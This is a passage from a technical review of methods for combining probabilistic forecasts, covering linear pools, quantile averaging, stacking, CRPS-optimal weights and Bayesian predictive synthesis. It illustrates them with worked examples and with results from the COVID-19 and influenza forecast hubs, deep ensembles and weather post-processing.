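For whole distributions, Hall and Mitchell proposed in 2007 that analysts choose the weights that would have given the linear pool the best average log score:

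maximize (1/T) Σₜ log( Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢₜ(yₜ) ),

where fᵢₜ is the density that component i issued for occasion t before the outcome yₜ was known. Geweke and Amisano developed the theory of these pools in 2011.

Suppose model A gives the outcome a density of 0.4 in 60% of weeks and 0.1 in the rest, and model B does the reverse. The average log score of the pool is

0.6 log(0.1 + 0.3w) + 0.4 log(0.4 − 0.3w),

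where w is the weight on A. It is highest at w = 2/3. The pool then scores −1.366, compared with −1.386 for equal weights, −1.471 for A alone and −1.748 for B alone.

With more models, a simple algorithm finds the weights. It starts with equal weights and calculates each model's share of the pool's density at each past outcome. Each model's average share becomes its new weight, and the calculation repeats until the weights settle. In the example, A supplies 80% of the density in its good weeks and 20% in the others, so its weight rises from 50% to 56% in the first round.

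The previous section's approximation, a loss of k/(2n) for k fitted parameters, gives a loss of 1/(2n) for estimating one weight. The best weights beat equal ones by 0.020, so the analyst needs about 25 independent weeks for the gain to match that loss.

### Why Bayesian model averaging ends with one model

Bayesian model averaging usually ends up as model selection because it multiplies each model's densities over time. If A and B start with equal probabilities, the odds in favour of A after n weeks are the product of the n weekly density ratios. Each good week for A multiplies the odds by 4, and each bad week divides them by 4. The odds are 16 to 1 after ten weeks with six good ones, and about a million to 1 after 50 weeks with 30 good ones. By then the average is almost entirely model A, which scores worse than equal weights.

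That would be correct if one of the models had generated all the outcomes. In the example, neither model is right every week, and the best forecast uses both.

Stacking, by contrast, chooses the weights that make the combination perform best on outcomes that weren't used to fit the models. One form maximizes the combination's past log score. A second model then gets some weight whenever its density, divided by the first model's density, averages more than 1 over the past outcomes. For B this average is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.75, so B gets some weight despite its poor average score. More data makes the estimated weight more precise but doesn't push it towards 0 or 1. Stacking can still select a single model if adding others doesn't improve the combination.

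Weights can also be chosen to improve calibration directly. In *Optimal density forecast combinations*, Gánics (2017) chooses the weights that bring the pool's past PIT values as close as possible to a uniform distribution. In simulations with moderate samples, one version of this method and the log-score method both estimated the weights precisely. For monthly US industrial production, the PIT-based weights produced better density forecasts than equal weights. Models using housing permits received more weight before and after the Great Recession, as did models using corporate bond spreads during and after the financial crisis.

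Uniform PIT values are a weak target, though. If the components were the ideal and climatological forecasters from the earlier simulation, putting all the weight on either would meet this target equally well, but the ideal forecaster would have a better log score and CRPS.

### Weights that minimize the CRPS

The CRPS leads to an explicit formula for two components. On any occasion, pooling improves on the components' weighted average score by w(1 − w) ∫ (F₁ − F₂)² dx. Let a₁ and a₂ be the components' mean scores over past occasions, and let d be the mean of that integral. The pool's mean score is

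w·a₁ + (1 − w)·a₂ − w(1 − w)·d.

Setting the slope with respect to w to zero gives a₁ − a₂ − (1 − 2w)d = 0, and therefore

w = 1/2 + (a₂ − a₁)/(2d),

cut to the range from 0 to 1. If a₁ = 1.0, a₂ = 1.2 and d = 0.5, the best weight on the first component is 0.7. The pool scores 0.955, compared with 0.975 for equal weights and 1.0 for the better component alone. That component would take all the weight only if its lead were at least as large as d. The Bates and Granger weight for two point forecasts follows from the same formula, with squared errors in place of a₁ and a₂ and the mean squared difference between the forecasts in place of d.

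A weight that differs from the best one by e worsens the expected score by e²d. The best weight here is 0.7, so equal weights and a weight of 0.9 both miss it by 0.2 and worsen the score by 0.02. If the difference between the two components' weekly scores has a standard deviation of 0.8, estimating the best weight from 16 independent weeks gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.2, treating d as known. With fewer weeks, equal weights are the safer choice.

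Equal weights also depend on who submits a forecast. Suppose a third team submits a copy of the worse model. Equal weighting then gives the better model a third of the weight, and the pool's score worsens from 0.975 to 1.022. The CRPS weights would still give the better model 0.7 and divide the remaining 0.3 between the two copies.

For any number of components, the quantity to minimize is

Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ − Σ wⱼwₗdⱼₗ,

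where the second sum runs over all pairs of components. Allen and colleagues prove that finding the best weights is a convex quadratic programme under every kernel score, including the CRPS. In their notation, the problem is to minimize ½wᵀAw + cᵀw with weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. The matrix A records how similar each pair of forecasts has been, and c records, with a minus sign, how similar each forecast has been to the outcomes. The solution therefore favours forecasts that were close to the outcomes but not to one another.

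A convex problem has no false minima where the search could get stuck, and standard software solves it quickly. The analyst can also count recent occasions more heavily, or use the energy score to find weights for joint forecasts of several quantities.

### Pulling the weights back

An analyst can compromise between estimated and equal weights. In the two-component example, suppose the estimated weight is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected loss from using it is 0.02, the same as from using equal weights. Moving the estimate halfway to 0.5 halves the expected loss to 0.01.

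Su and colleagues pull the weights towards a more informative starting point, and also use the current forecasts. In its simplest form, their method minimizes

Σ wᵢ²(μᵢ − μ̄)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)².

The μᵢ are the current point forecasts, μ̄ is their simple mean, and the sᵢ are weights based on past performance. The first term moves weight away from forecasts far from the group, and the second pulls the weights towards sᵢ. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and its value comes from trial forecasts on past data.

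For example, if the forecasts are 8,000, 9,000 and 13,000 admissions, setting λ = 0 gives weights of about 18%, 73% and 8% and a combined forecast of 9,143, compared with a simple mean of 10,000. When λ is very large, the weights depend only on past performance.

Averaging six versions of this method gave errors 2.3% to 6.2% lower than the simple mean's for Walmart sales, depending on how many teams took part. In the survey, errors were 4.1% lower for GDP growth, 5.7% lower for changes in unemployment and 2.5% lower for inflation. These tests used point forecasts, and the method might behave differently with distributions. In a linear pool, moving weight away from outlying forecasts would tend to narrow the combined distribution, which would make the forecast worse if the components were overconfident. Su and colleagues acknowledge that an outlying forecaster may know something the others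 don't.

### Weights that vary by quantile and over time

One model may be better at forecasting ordinary weeks and another at forecasting surges. Because the CRPS is twice the integral of the quantile score over all probability levels, an analyst who averages quantiles can choose the weights separately at each level. On the data used for fitting, separate weights can't score worse than one set for the whole distribution. Berrisch and Ziel developed this idea in 2023 as CRPS learning, which also updates the weights after each outcome.

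Suppose an update of this kind starts from the equally weighted quantile average of N(7,1) and N(10,1). Its 90% quantile is 9.78, and those of the components are 8.28 and 11.28. If the outcome is above 9.78, a higher quantile would have scored better, so the update gives more weight to the second model; if the outcome is below, it gives more weight to the first. The slope of the quantile score sets the size of the change, which on a logarithmic scale is nine times as large for outcomes above the quantile as for those below. With a learning rate of 0.1, one outcome above raises the second model's weight from 50% to 56.7%, while one below lowers it to 49.3%. When the combined quantile is the true 90% quantile, outcomes fall below it nine times as often as above it, so the two effects roughly balance.

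Using the slope matters because an update that instead multiplied each model's weight by an exponential function of that model's own past score would tend to concentrate the weight on the best single model. With the log score and a learning rate of 1, that update would be exactly Bayesian model averaging.

Giving each model a separate weight at each quantile level requires many estimates. Ten models and 99 levels need 990 weights. Analysts can smooth the weights across neighbouring levels, so that evidence about the 90% quantile also helps set the weights at the 89% quantile, but they still have to sort any quantiles that cross. Letting the weights adapt over time also reduces the effective amount of data. If each week counts 5% less than the one after it, all past weeks together count only as much as 20 weeks at full weight.

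Allen and colleagues tried a related method on operational wind speed forecasts, where each model produced a set of simulated speeds. They gave separate weights to each model's lowest value, second-lowest value and so on, then pooled all the weighted values. Extra weight on the extreme ranks can widen a forecast that is too narrow, so the method corrects calibration as it combines the models. Its forecasts were 10% to 18% more accurate than those from a linear pool with one fitted weight per model, and 20% to 30% more accurate than those from an equally weighted pool.

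### Bayesian predictive synthesis

Weights that sum to 1 cannot remove a bias that all the forecasts share. Bayesian predictive synthesis treats each forecast as evidence about the outcome and models how the two are related. In the version that McAlinn and West introduced in 2019, the outcome is

y = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + ν,

where xᵢ is a draw from forecaster i's distribution and ν is normal noise with variance v. The intercept θ₀ corrects shared bias. The coefficients need not be positive or sum to 1, and all the parameters can change over time.

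Suppose the forecasts are N(7,1) and N(10,1), both coefficients are 0.5, the intercept is −0.5 and v is 0.4. The combined forecast has mean −0.5 + 3.5 + 5 = 8 and variance 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.9. It is narrower than either component, whereas the equal linear pool has variance 3.25. The past data determine v, so the combined forecast can also be wider than the components.

The method estimates the coefficients jointly, as in a regression, so it can allow for overlap between forecasters. If two forecasters nearly always agree, the sum of their coefficients can be estimated much better than either coefficient alone, and the pair doesn't automatically count twice. Because the method has many parameters, it relies on prior distributions that start the coefficients near equal weights and let them change slowly.

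### Forecasters who come and go

A survey's respondents usually change from round to round. If three forecasters expect inflation of 2%, 2% and 5%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their equally weighted pool has a mean of 3% and a variance of 2.25. If the third skips a round, the mean falls to 2% and the variance to 0.25, even though nothing in the economy has changed.

*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) adapts predictive synthesis to this problem by keeping absent forecasters in the model and inferring their likely forecasts from those that arrived. Suppose two forecasters have coefficients of 0.5, equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. If one is absent, the other's coefficient rises to 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, the intercept adjusts for the difference in their usual forecasts, and the variance grows because the missing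 forecast is uncertain. When a new forecaster joins, the analyst has to supply a prior for the new coefficient.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on one-year-ahead inflation forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey. They used the 16 forecasters with the longest records, out of more than 130, and evaluated 57 quarters. The method reduced the root mean squared error by 7% to 8% compared with equally weighting whoever responded, and improved the total log score by 32 to 33, or almost 0.6 per quarter. Filling each gap with the forecaster's last submission lowered the total log score by 8.45, and weights based on past squared errors lowered it by about 0.9.

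It is less clear that the treatment of absences produced the gain. Unlike its rivals, the method also had an intercept, changing coefficients and its own estimate of the variance. Most of its advantage came during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed, when the intercept became much more influential. Johnson and colleagues also ran the model with an assumed correlation of zero, so that no absent forecaster's influence passed to the others. The point forecasts were then 13% to 16% worse than equal weighting, but the log score gain was still about 30. So most of that gain did not depend on inferring absent forecasters' views from those of the others.

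### Weights that depend on the outcome

Predictive synthesis can also produce a linear pool whose weights change across the range of possible outcomes. The combined density is

p(y) = w₀h₀(y) + w₁(y)h₁(y) + … + wₙ(y)hₙ(y),

where the hᵢ are the components' densities and h₀ is a baseline that covers what they miss. One forecast could then dominate near the centre and another in the tails.

An earlier proposal modeled these weights as bell-shaped curves whose maximum heights summed to 1. Raising one maximum lowers the other, so two models can't each have full weight in their own region. In *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, Matano and Irie (2026) show that the fitted curves can become almost flat, which makes the weights nearly constant. They replace the curves with a softmax function, which sets the weights from the models' scores at each outcome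 value and can shift almost all the weight from one model to another.

Two simulations tested the methods. In the first, one component was accurate near the centre and the other in the tails. In the second, one component suited the left side of the distribution and the other the right, but both were also biased and had the wrong spread. The table shows log scores on 10,000 new outcomes. The last two methods also correct bias in the components.

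| Simulation | Outcomes used for fitting | Equal weights | Constant log-score weights | Bell-shaped weights | Quadratic softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre and tails | 10 | −2.651 | −2.500 | −2.626 | −2.531 |
| Centre and tails | 1,000 | −2.645 | −2.499 | −2.501 | −2.469 |
| Left and right, with errors | 10 | −2.224 | −2.209 | −1.995 | −1.948 |
| Left and right, with errors | 1,000 | −2.191 | −2.069 | −1.828 | −1.823 |

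In the first simulation, constant weights did best when there were ten outcomes. In the second simulation, the bell-shaped weights were nearly constant and still scored almost as well as the softmax weights, so the large gains came mostly from correcting the components. Each result comes from a single simulated dataset, so small differences mean little.

Matano and Irie also used real forecasts of daily revenue at two cinemas. A single expert gave five quantiles for each film programme, and the method combined them as if each came from a different forecaster. The quadratic softmax version improved the CRPS by 2.4% at one cinema and 0.9% at the other, compared with fitting a normal distribution to the quantiles. The evaluation covered only 26 and 21 programmes.

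### Weights chosen for a decision

A shop deciding how much stock to hold needs only one quantile of a demand forecast. If each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 9, the cheapest policy is to stock up to the 90% quantile. The cost is then ten times the quantile score at that level. Weights that minimize the CRPS balance accuracy across all quantile levels, including many that the shop never uses.

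Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, compared weights chosen for accuracy, measured by the version of the CRPS for counts, for cost, and for both. They pooled four forecasting methods for 28,903 series of daily Walmart sales and 5,000 series of monthly demand for Royal Air Force spare parts. For the Walmart series, they chose the weights using 56 days of sales and tested them on the next 28 days. For the spare parts, they used six months of demand and tested on the next six. The table shows the cost for three stocking levels. The best single method is the one that had the lowest cost in the test period, which nobody could have known in advance.

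| Data and stocking quantile | Equal weights | Accuracy weights | Cost weights | Weights for both | Best single method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart, 80% | 65.6 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Walmart, 90% | 93.9 | 93.9 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| Walmart, 95% | 124.5 | 124.9 | 121.6 | 122.3 | 129.1 |
| Spare parts, 80% | 35.5 | 36.2 | 32.2 | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| Spare parts, 90% | 73.1 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 72.7 | 70.9 |
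| Spare parts, 95% | 132.7 | 132.5 | 135.9 | 134.4 | 135.1 |

Cost weights led to lower costs than equal weights in five of the six settings, usually by 1% to 2%. The exception was spare parts at the 95% level, where they led to even higher costs than accuracy weights. Estimation error is a likely reason, because six months of demand contain very little information about an event expected once in 20 months. Accuracy weights are based on how well the whole distribution fits every outcome, so they may be more stable even when the decision depends on one quantile.

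Choosing weights to reduce cost can also make the rest of the distribution less accurate. For Walmart sales at the 95% level, the accuracy score was 1.75 with cost weights and 1.19 with equal weights, where lower is better. Wang, Kang and colleagues searched for weights where neither cost nor accuracy could improve without worsening the other, then selected a compromise. At the same level, the compromise had an accuracy score of 1.14 and cost less than 1% more than the cost weights. The methods ranked in broadly the same order on cost when the true cost of unmet demand was up to 20% higher or lower than the value used to choose the weights.

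## What did the COVID-19 forecasts show?

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub gave researchers an unusually large set of forecasts for comparing the two averages. The hub began in April 2020, and *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* counts hundreds of thousands of predictions in that year alone. Each week, teams from universities, companies and government-affiliated groups forecast deaths one to four weeks ahead for the country and the states. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, from the 1% to the 99% level. About half of the teams used compartmental models, which track how people move between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. The others used statistical methods, machine learning or simulations of individual people.

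The hub also published a combined forecast, which the CDC used in its official communications. It was at first a quantile average, but the organizers switched to the median of the quantiles in July 2020 and, for deaths, to a weighted median in November 2021.

### Four averages on the same forecasts

Yu and colleagues used the hub's death forecasts to compare the linear pool, the quantile average, angular averaging (along parallel sloping lines) and radial averaging (along lines whose slope varies across the distribution). The forecasts came from 84 weeks between June 2020 and January 2022 and covered the nation, the 50 states and Washington, DC (52 series). They gave equal weight to every team that passed the hub's screening, which meant about five teams at the start and about 35 in most weeks. To build each CDF, they joined the 23 quantiles with straight lines. Their score is twice the quantile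 score, averaged over the 23 levels. It approximates the CRPS and is measured in deaths.

The two basic averages have no parameters. For the other two, Yu and colleagues chose the parameters with the best past score, separately for each series and forecast horizon. They began with the first 42 weeks as training data and then added one week at a time, so the results below cover forecasts from the last 42 weeks. The states, counting Washington, DC as one, are divided by total deaths into three groups of 17 series each.

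| | Linear pool | Quantile average | Angular | Radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, nation | 779.50 | 682.35 | 707.03 | 693.32 |
| Score, high-mortality states | 57.77 | 60.93 | 57.31 | 56.63 |
| Score, medium-mortality states | 23.79 | 24.65 | 23.43 | 23.36 |
| Score, low-mortality states | 7.57 | 7.86 | 7.40 | 7.26 |
| Score, mean of all 52 series | 44.13 | 43.67 | 42.41 | 41.86 |
| Skill against the pool, nation | 0 | 12.46% | 9.30% | 11.06% |
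| Skill against the pool, all 52 series | 0 | −4.51% | 2.17% | 3.97% |

Radial averaging scored best in all three groups of states, and the quantile average scored best for the nation. The fitted methods might have had a smaller advantage in real time, because the study used death counts as they stood on 15 January 2022, and states sometimes revised their first reports heavily. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, warn that a combination trained on revised data can have a substantial advantage over one trained on the data available at the time. The two basic averages use no past outcomes, so using revised data doesn't change their forecasts.

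### How the aggregation of scores changes the ranking

The quantile average has a better mean score than the pool (43.67 against 44.13), but its overall skill is −4.51%. The results differ because mean score and overall skill weight the series differently.

The mean score is calculated from errors measured in deaths. National death counts are far larger than any state's, so the national series accounts for 34% of the pool's total score. Switching from the pool to the quantile average lowers the national score by 97 deaths and raises the scores of the 51 states by 73 deaths in total. The mean therefore improves, even though the average score gets worse in every group of states. Without the national series, the pool would have the better mean, at 29.7 compared with 31.1 for the quantile average.

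To calculate overall skill, Yu and colleagues divided each method's score by the pool's score in the same series, took the geometric mean of the 52 ratios and subtracted it from 1. This gives the national series the same weight as Vermont's. The quantile average's 12.46% gain in the national series therefore affects its overall skill much less than its losses of 7.19%, 1.78% and 5.72% in the high-, medium- and low-mortality states.

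The ratios are more useful for choosing a single method for 52 separate health departments. The mean is more useful for judging the total size of the errors, although it includes the same deaths twice, once in a state and once in the nation.

The forecast horizon also affects the ranking. Judged by the mean of all 52 series, the pool did better one and two weeks ahead, and the quantile average did better three and four weeks ahead. Judged by the geometric mean, the pool did better at every horizon. For the national series, the quantile average's gain grew from 6.7% at one week to 16.4% at four weeks.

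### The centre and the tails

With scores averaged over all series and horizons, the pool was most accurate for quantiles between about the 40% and 80% levels, with radial averaging close behind. In the right tail, the quantile average and radial averaging did much better than the pool and angular averaging. Below the 40% level, angular and radial averaging had the best scores.

The interval widths fit this pattern. The pool's 95% intervals were 706 deaths wide on average, nearly twice the quantile average's 377. The 50% intervals were much closer in width, at 145 deaths for the pool and 117 for the quantile average. The pool was less well calibrated than the other methods at most levels. The quantile average had the best calibration at the lower levels, but its left tail was too short.

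Results differed widely between states in the first 42 weeks. In Utah, the quantile average did better in both tails and the pool did better in the centre, while in Arkansas the reverse was true. Yu and colleagues chose a version of radial averaging flexible enough to reproduce the patterns they saw in almost all the states. But there is little evidence about the tails in any one state. With 42 weeks and four horizons, deaths should exceed a calibrated 97.5% quantile only about four times, and those may all come from the same wave.

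### One bad forecast among many

Teams sometimes submitted absurd forecasts because of software errors, wrong assumptions or odd data. In one week, 25 of the 26 four-week national forecasts stayed within 100,000 deaths, while the other ranged into the millions.

Such a forecast distorts the whole quantile average but mainly the upper tail of the linear pool. Suppose 25 teams forecast 10,000 deaths with a standard deviation of 1,000, and one team forecasts 1,010,000 with the same standard deviation. Every quantile of the quantile average rises by 1,000,000/26, or about 38,500 deaths, so its median is about 48,500. The pool's median rises only to 10,050. But the bad forecast makes up 1/26 of the pool's probability, or 3.8%, so the pool's 97.5% and 99% quantiles are both above a million.

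If 10,000 people die, the quantile average does far worse overall, with a score of about 37,700 deaths against 3,300 for the pool. At the 97.5% level alone, the quantile average does better, with a quantile score of about 1,000 against 25,000 for the pool. Outliers may therefore partly explain why the pool did better in the centre and the quantile average did better in the far right tail.

The fitted methods were also vulnerable to extreme forecasts. Yu and colleagues trace radial averaging's poor results in a few states to a single team, which submitted extreme forecasts in two weeks. The first week's forecasts markedly worsened the average score. Yu and colleagues argue that radial averaging could have adjusted its parameters by the second, and they suggest trimming the forecasts with the most extreme means before averaging. Ray and colleagues point out that such screening is difficult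 because, when deaths or cases grew exponentially, sometimes only one or two models had predicted it, and those forecasts also looked like outliers.

### A longer test period

Taylor and Meng had used the same 84 weeks of forecasts to test angular averaging, but with only the first ten weeks as initial training data, so their results cover 74 weeks, including the 42 that Yu and colleagues scored. The table shows how much the quantile average improved on the pool in each study. A negative number means the pool did better.

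| How the scores are aggregated | Last 42 weeks | Last 74 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| National series only | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| Mean of all 52 series | 1.0% | −5.5% |
| Mean of the 51 states | −4.8% | −11.4% |
| Geometric mean of the ratios, all 52 series | −4.5% | −5.0% |

Over the longer period, the linear pool also has the better mean score across all 52 series. Subtracting the shorter period's results from the longer period's suggests that, in the 32 additional weeks, the linear pool and the quantile average scored about the same for the nation, while the quantile average scored roughly a quarter worse in the high-mortality states. The geometric mean changed much less between the two periods.

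Angular averaging with a fitted angle improved on the pool by 0.8%, measured by the geometric mean. A fixed angle of 67.5 degrees everywhere would have improved on it by 1.4%, and one of 45 degrees by 0.2%. Nobody could have known in advance which fixed angle would do best, but the comparison shows how little the fitting achieved with so few weeks of data. Choosing whichever of the two basic averages had the better past score did 1.0% worse than always using the pool.

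Some simpler changes helped more. Removing the forecasts with the lowest and highest means before pooling improved on the plain pool by 2.8%, the largest overall gain of any method in the study. Weighting each team by the inverse of its past score improved the pool by 2.0%. The same weights reduced the quantile average's deficit from 5.0% to 1.0%. The beta-transformed pool had the best national score, 14.6% better than the plain pool's, but was 1.4% worse than the plain pool overall.

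### Medians and performance weights

Other studies of the hub's forecasts combined only quantiles, so they can't show whether a linear pool would have done better, but they do show how much outliers hurt the quantile average. Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, compared the quantile average with the median of the quantiles over the same 74 weeks. For weekly deaths, the median was 6.6% better overall but 1.9% worse at the national level.

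The timing of the median's advantage helps to explain the difference between the two test periods above. In the high-mortality states, the median beat the quantile average by 14.9% in the first 37 weeks and was 1.3% worse in the last 37. Robustness therefore helped most in the earlier weeks, when the quantile average also did badly against the pool. In an example from Ray and colleagues, some models produced extreme forecasts after a large spike in Ohio's reported deaths in February 2021. The state later reassigned those deaths to earlier weeks.

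For cumulative deaths, the total since the start of the pandemic, the median was 43% better than the quantile average. This time most of the advantage came in the second half of the test period, when it reached 66%. Taylor and Taylor's earlier analysis of cumulative deaths, *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States* (2023), covered the 40 weeks to January 2021. It found that the quantile average generally beat the median except in the first ten weeks, a result that a few more outliers were enough to reverse.

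Ray and colleagues tested whether using models' past performance could improve the hub's combined forecast. They compared equally weighted means and medians of the quantiles with trained versions, which kept the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave the better-scoring ones more weight. They fixed the methods on 3 May 2021 and evaluated them on new forecasts until March 2022.

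Training the combination improved the forecasts of deaths but worsened those of cases. A few models were consistently good at forecasting deaths, perhaps because reported cases are an early sign of them. Cases had no comparable early sign, and the best model changed from one phase of a wave to the next. In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It then predicted continued growth as the wave began to recede, and within weeks it had the worst score. The trained combination gave it more weight just as its forecasts failed. In January 2022, Ray and colleagues reran the trained median on all past forecast dates and found that limiting each model's weight to about 20% or 30% would have greatly improved the case forecasts.

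The trained methods also did worse than the equally weighted median in Europe, for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so a country often had only a handful of forecasts from the ten selected models.

Ray and colleagues considered the linear pool as a possible remedy for poor calibration because its distribution would widen when the models disagreed. They expected it to need a way to screen out extreme forecasts.

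### Influenza forecasts after the pandemic

A direct comparison from another hub favours the pool more clearly. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts from 42 models of weekly influenza admissions. The forecasts came from FluSight, CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, and covered 53 weeks in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons. All the combinations used equal weights, and the scores below exclude the national series.

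| | Linear pool | Median of quantiles | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted interval score | 34.4 | 37.7 | 39.5 |
| Mean absolute error of the median forecast | 52.4 | 52.1 | 54.6 |
| Outcomes inside the 50% interval | 57% | 48% | 46% |
| Outcomes inside the 95% interval | 96% | 81% | 78% |

The pool's weighted interval score was 13% better than the quantile average's. Most component models were overconfident, and the pool's extra width brought its 95% intervals close to the right coverage, although its 50% intervals were too wide. The quantile average also had the largest errors in its median forecasts. The assumed shape of the tails had almost no effect on the pool's score, which was 34.393 with normal tails and 34.394 with lognormal tails.

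These scores are again plain means, so weeks and states with many admissions count most. The 2022–23 season had an unusually early and large peak, and the pool's advantage was greatest when models missed it. In the milder 2021–22 season, the quantile methods did better. Shandross and colleagues expect the pool's wide intervals to be a disadvantage in other calm periods and call for tests on more seasons.

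Forecasts from before the pandemic suggest that the plain linear pool can be improved. *Comparison of Combination Methods to Create Calibrated Ensemble Forecasts for Seasonal Influenza* (2022) covers the seasons from 2016–17 to 2018–19. Beta-transformed pools had better average log scores than equally weighted and weighted linear pools at every weekly horizon, although they tended to predict slightly too little influenza. The study did not include quantile averages. Shandross and colleagues report that a trimmed linear pool had performed best for longer-term COVID-19 projections, where models tended to be more overconfident.

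## What have comparisons in weather, economics and expert judgement found?

The epidemic hubs combined models that dozens of teams had built independently. In other fields, the forecasts may be nearly identical, or may come from experts whose estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Which averaging method works better depends on how much the forecasts differ.

### Neural networks that differ only by chance

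A deep ensemble is a set of copies of one neural network, trained on the same data from different random starting settings, so each copy gives a slightly different forecast. These differences are noise, which in theory favours the quantile average.

Schulz and Lerch tested this in 2022 with networks that forecast a normal distribution, a quantile function or a histogram. In each simulation, they trained on 6,000 examples and tested on 10,000, combined 2 to 40 networks with equal weights, and repeated the procedure 50 times.

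In one simulation, the outcomes were normally distributed and the networks that predicted normal distributions were well calibrated. Skill was measured as the share of the gap between the average network's CRPS and an ideal forecaster's that a combination closes. The quantile average had a skill of up to 12.5%, and the linear pool at most 2.5%. For example, if the average network scores 1.02 and the ideal forecaster 1.00, a skill of 12.5% means a combined score of 1.0175.

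Sampling error may explain part of the pool's small disadvantage. Schulz and Lerch scored the pool using 1,000 random draws, whereas a quantile average of normal forecasts is itself normal and can be scored without them. Replacing a calibrated normal forecast with 1,000 draws raises its expected CRPS by 0.1%, which would be 5% of the gap in this example.

In another simulation the outcomes were skewed, so the normal networks' forecasts had the wrong shape. The pool beat the quantile average for these networks, even though its intervals were the widest and their coverage was further from the target. A likely reason is that the quantile average of normal forecasts is always normal, while the pool can take other shapes. The two methods did about equally well for the quantile-function networks, and the quantile average did better for the histogram networks.

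The networks in the case study corrected weather-model forecasts of wind gusts in Germany up to 18 hours ahead. The pool reduced the average network's CRPS by up to 1.6% for the normal-type and quantile-function networks, and the quantile average did better for all three types. (In this case the percentages refer to the CRPS itself, so they are not comparable with those from the simulations.)

Schulz and Lerch also fitted a more flexible quantile average,

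Q(p) = a + w (Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)),

where a shifts the distribution and w can differ from 1/n. For N(7,1) and N(10,1), w = 0.6 and a = −1.7 give a normal distribution with mean 8.5 and standard deviation 1.2, instead of 1. Fitting both parameters helped most with the histogram networks, which had the largest systematic errors. But fitting a made the average bias worse, because gusts were somewhat weaker in the test data than in the data used for fitting.

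### A broader test of the same question

In 2026, Schulz and Lerch published a revised study with Lutz Köhler that covered 12 data sets with 308 to almost 379,000 records each. They created ensembles in seven ways. Some involved training several networks, for example on different resamples of the data. Others drew many forecasts from one trained network, for example by switching off random parts of it.

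The results were less one-sided in the broader test, where the pool and the quantile average each won about half the time for the normal and quantile-function networks. For the histogram networks, which were more often underconfident, the quantile average won about three-quarters of the time. Across all the tests, the pool tended to rank higher when the networks' 90% intervals contained too few outcomes, and the quantile average tended to rank higher when the networks were calibrated or underconfident.

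The pool did not always score best when the networks were overconfident. On a data set of 8,192 records, the normal and histogram networks were overconfident, but pooling widened their forecasts too much. The quantile average was close to calibrated and scored better. On 506 records of Boston house prices, the normal and quantile-function networks were much more overconfident, and pooling made them close to calibrated and gave the best score. This fits the earlier variance model, in which the pool is justified only if overconfidence is large compared with disagreement.

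The quantile average generally beat the pool more often on larger data sets. Networks trained on few examples tend to fit them too closely and become overconfident, which favours the pool. Exceptions included a protein data set with 45,730 records, where the pool was clearly better.

Schulz and Lerch found no link between an ensemble's diversity and which average ranked higher. This doesn't necessarily contradict the variance model, which uses disagreement relative to the networks' stated variance and squared errors. Schulz and Lerch measured how far apart the networks' means were relative to how much those means varied from case to case.

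Combining two networks achieved almost half of the largest gain observed, and combining eight achieved about 90%. The variance model predicts similar shares, because the gain in squared error from averaging n equally good forecasts is proportional to 1 − 1/n, which is 50% of the maximum for two forecasts and 87.5% for eight. Expected disagreement follows the same formula, which helps to explain why the pool's intervals widened up to about ten networks and then hardly changed.

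### Two distributions from one weather model

When the components are very similar, the choice of pool makes little difference. In *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, Baran and Lerch (2016) combined two forecasts of wind speed. Both were statistical corrections of the same set of weather-model runs, but one assumed a truncated normal distribution and the other a log-normal, whose heavier right tail suits strong winds better.

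They tested the methods on 27,481 forecasts for 101 stations in the western United States and on about nine months of forecasts for ten Hungarian cities. They re-estimated the parameters every day, using the previous 30 days of data for the US and the previous 43 for Hungary. The table shows the mean CRPS in metres per second.

| Method | Western US | Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected weather-model runs | 1.353 | 0.804 |
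| Truncated normal alone | 1.114 | 0.735 |
| Log-normal alone | 1.113 | 0.740 |
| Linear pool | 1.111 | 0.735 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 1.111 | 0.737 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 1.110 | 0.738 |
| Bayesian mixture of beta transformations | 1.106 | 0.738 |
| Mixture fitted in one step | 1.100 | 0.731 |

Correcting the weather model improved the US score by about 18%, and pooling the two corrected forecasts added only about 0.2%. The more elaborate pools were slightly better in the United States and slightly worse in Hungary, where the data covered only ten locations. The spread-adjusted and beta-transformed pools include the plain pool as a special case, so their worse scores in Hungary suggest overfitting.

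The best method was also a linear pool, but Baran and Lerch estimated its weight and both component distributions together. As in Gneiting and Ranjan's temperature test, components fitted to work well together did better than components fitted separately. Baran and Lerch did not test a quantile average.

### Forecasting the first hard freeze

Weather forecasts can differ more when they come from different systems. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues forecast the first day after 1 October with an average temperature below 0 °C at 103 locations in Norway and neighbouring areas, for the 20 autumns from 1999 to 2018.

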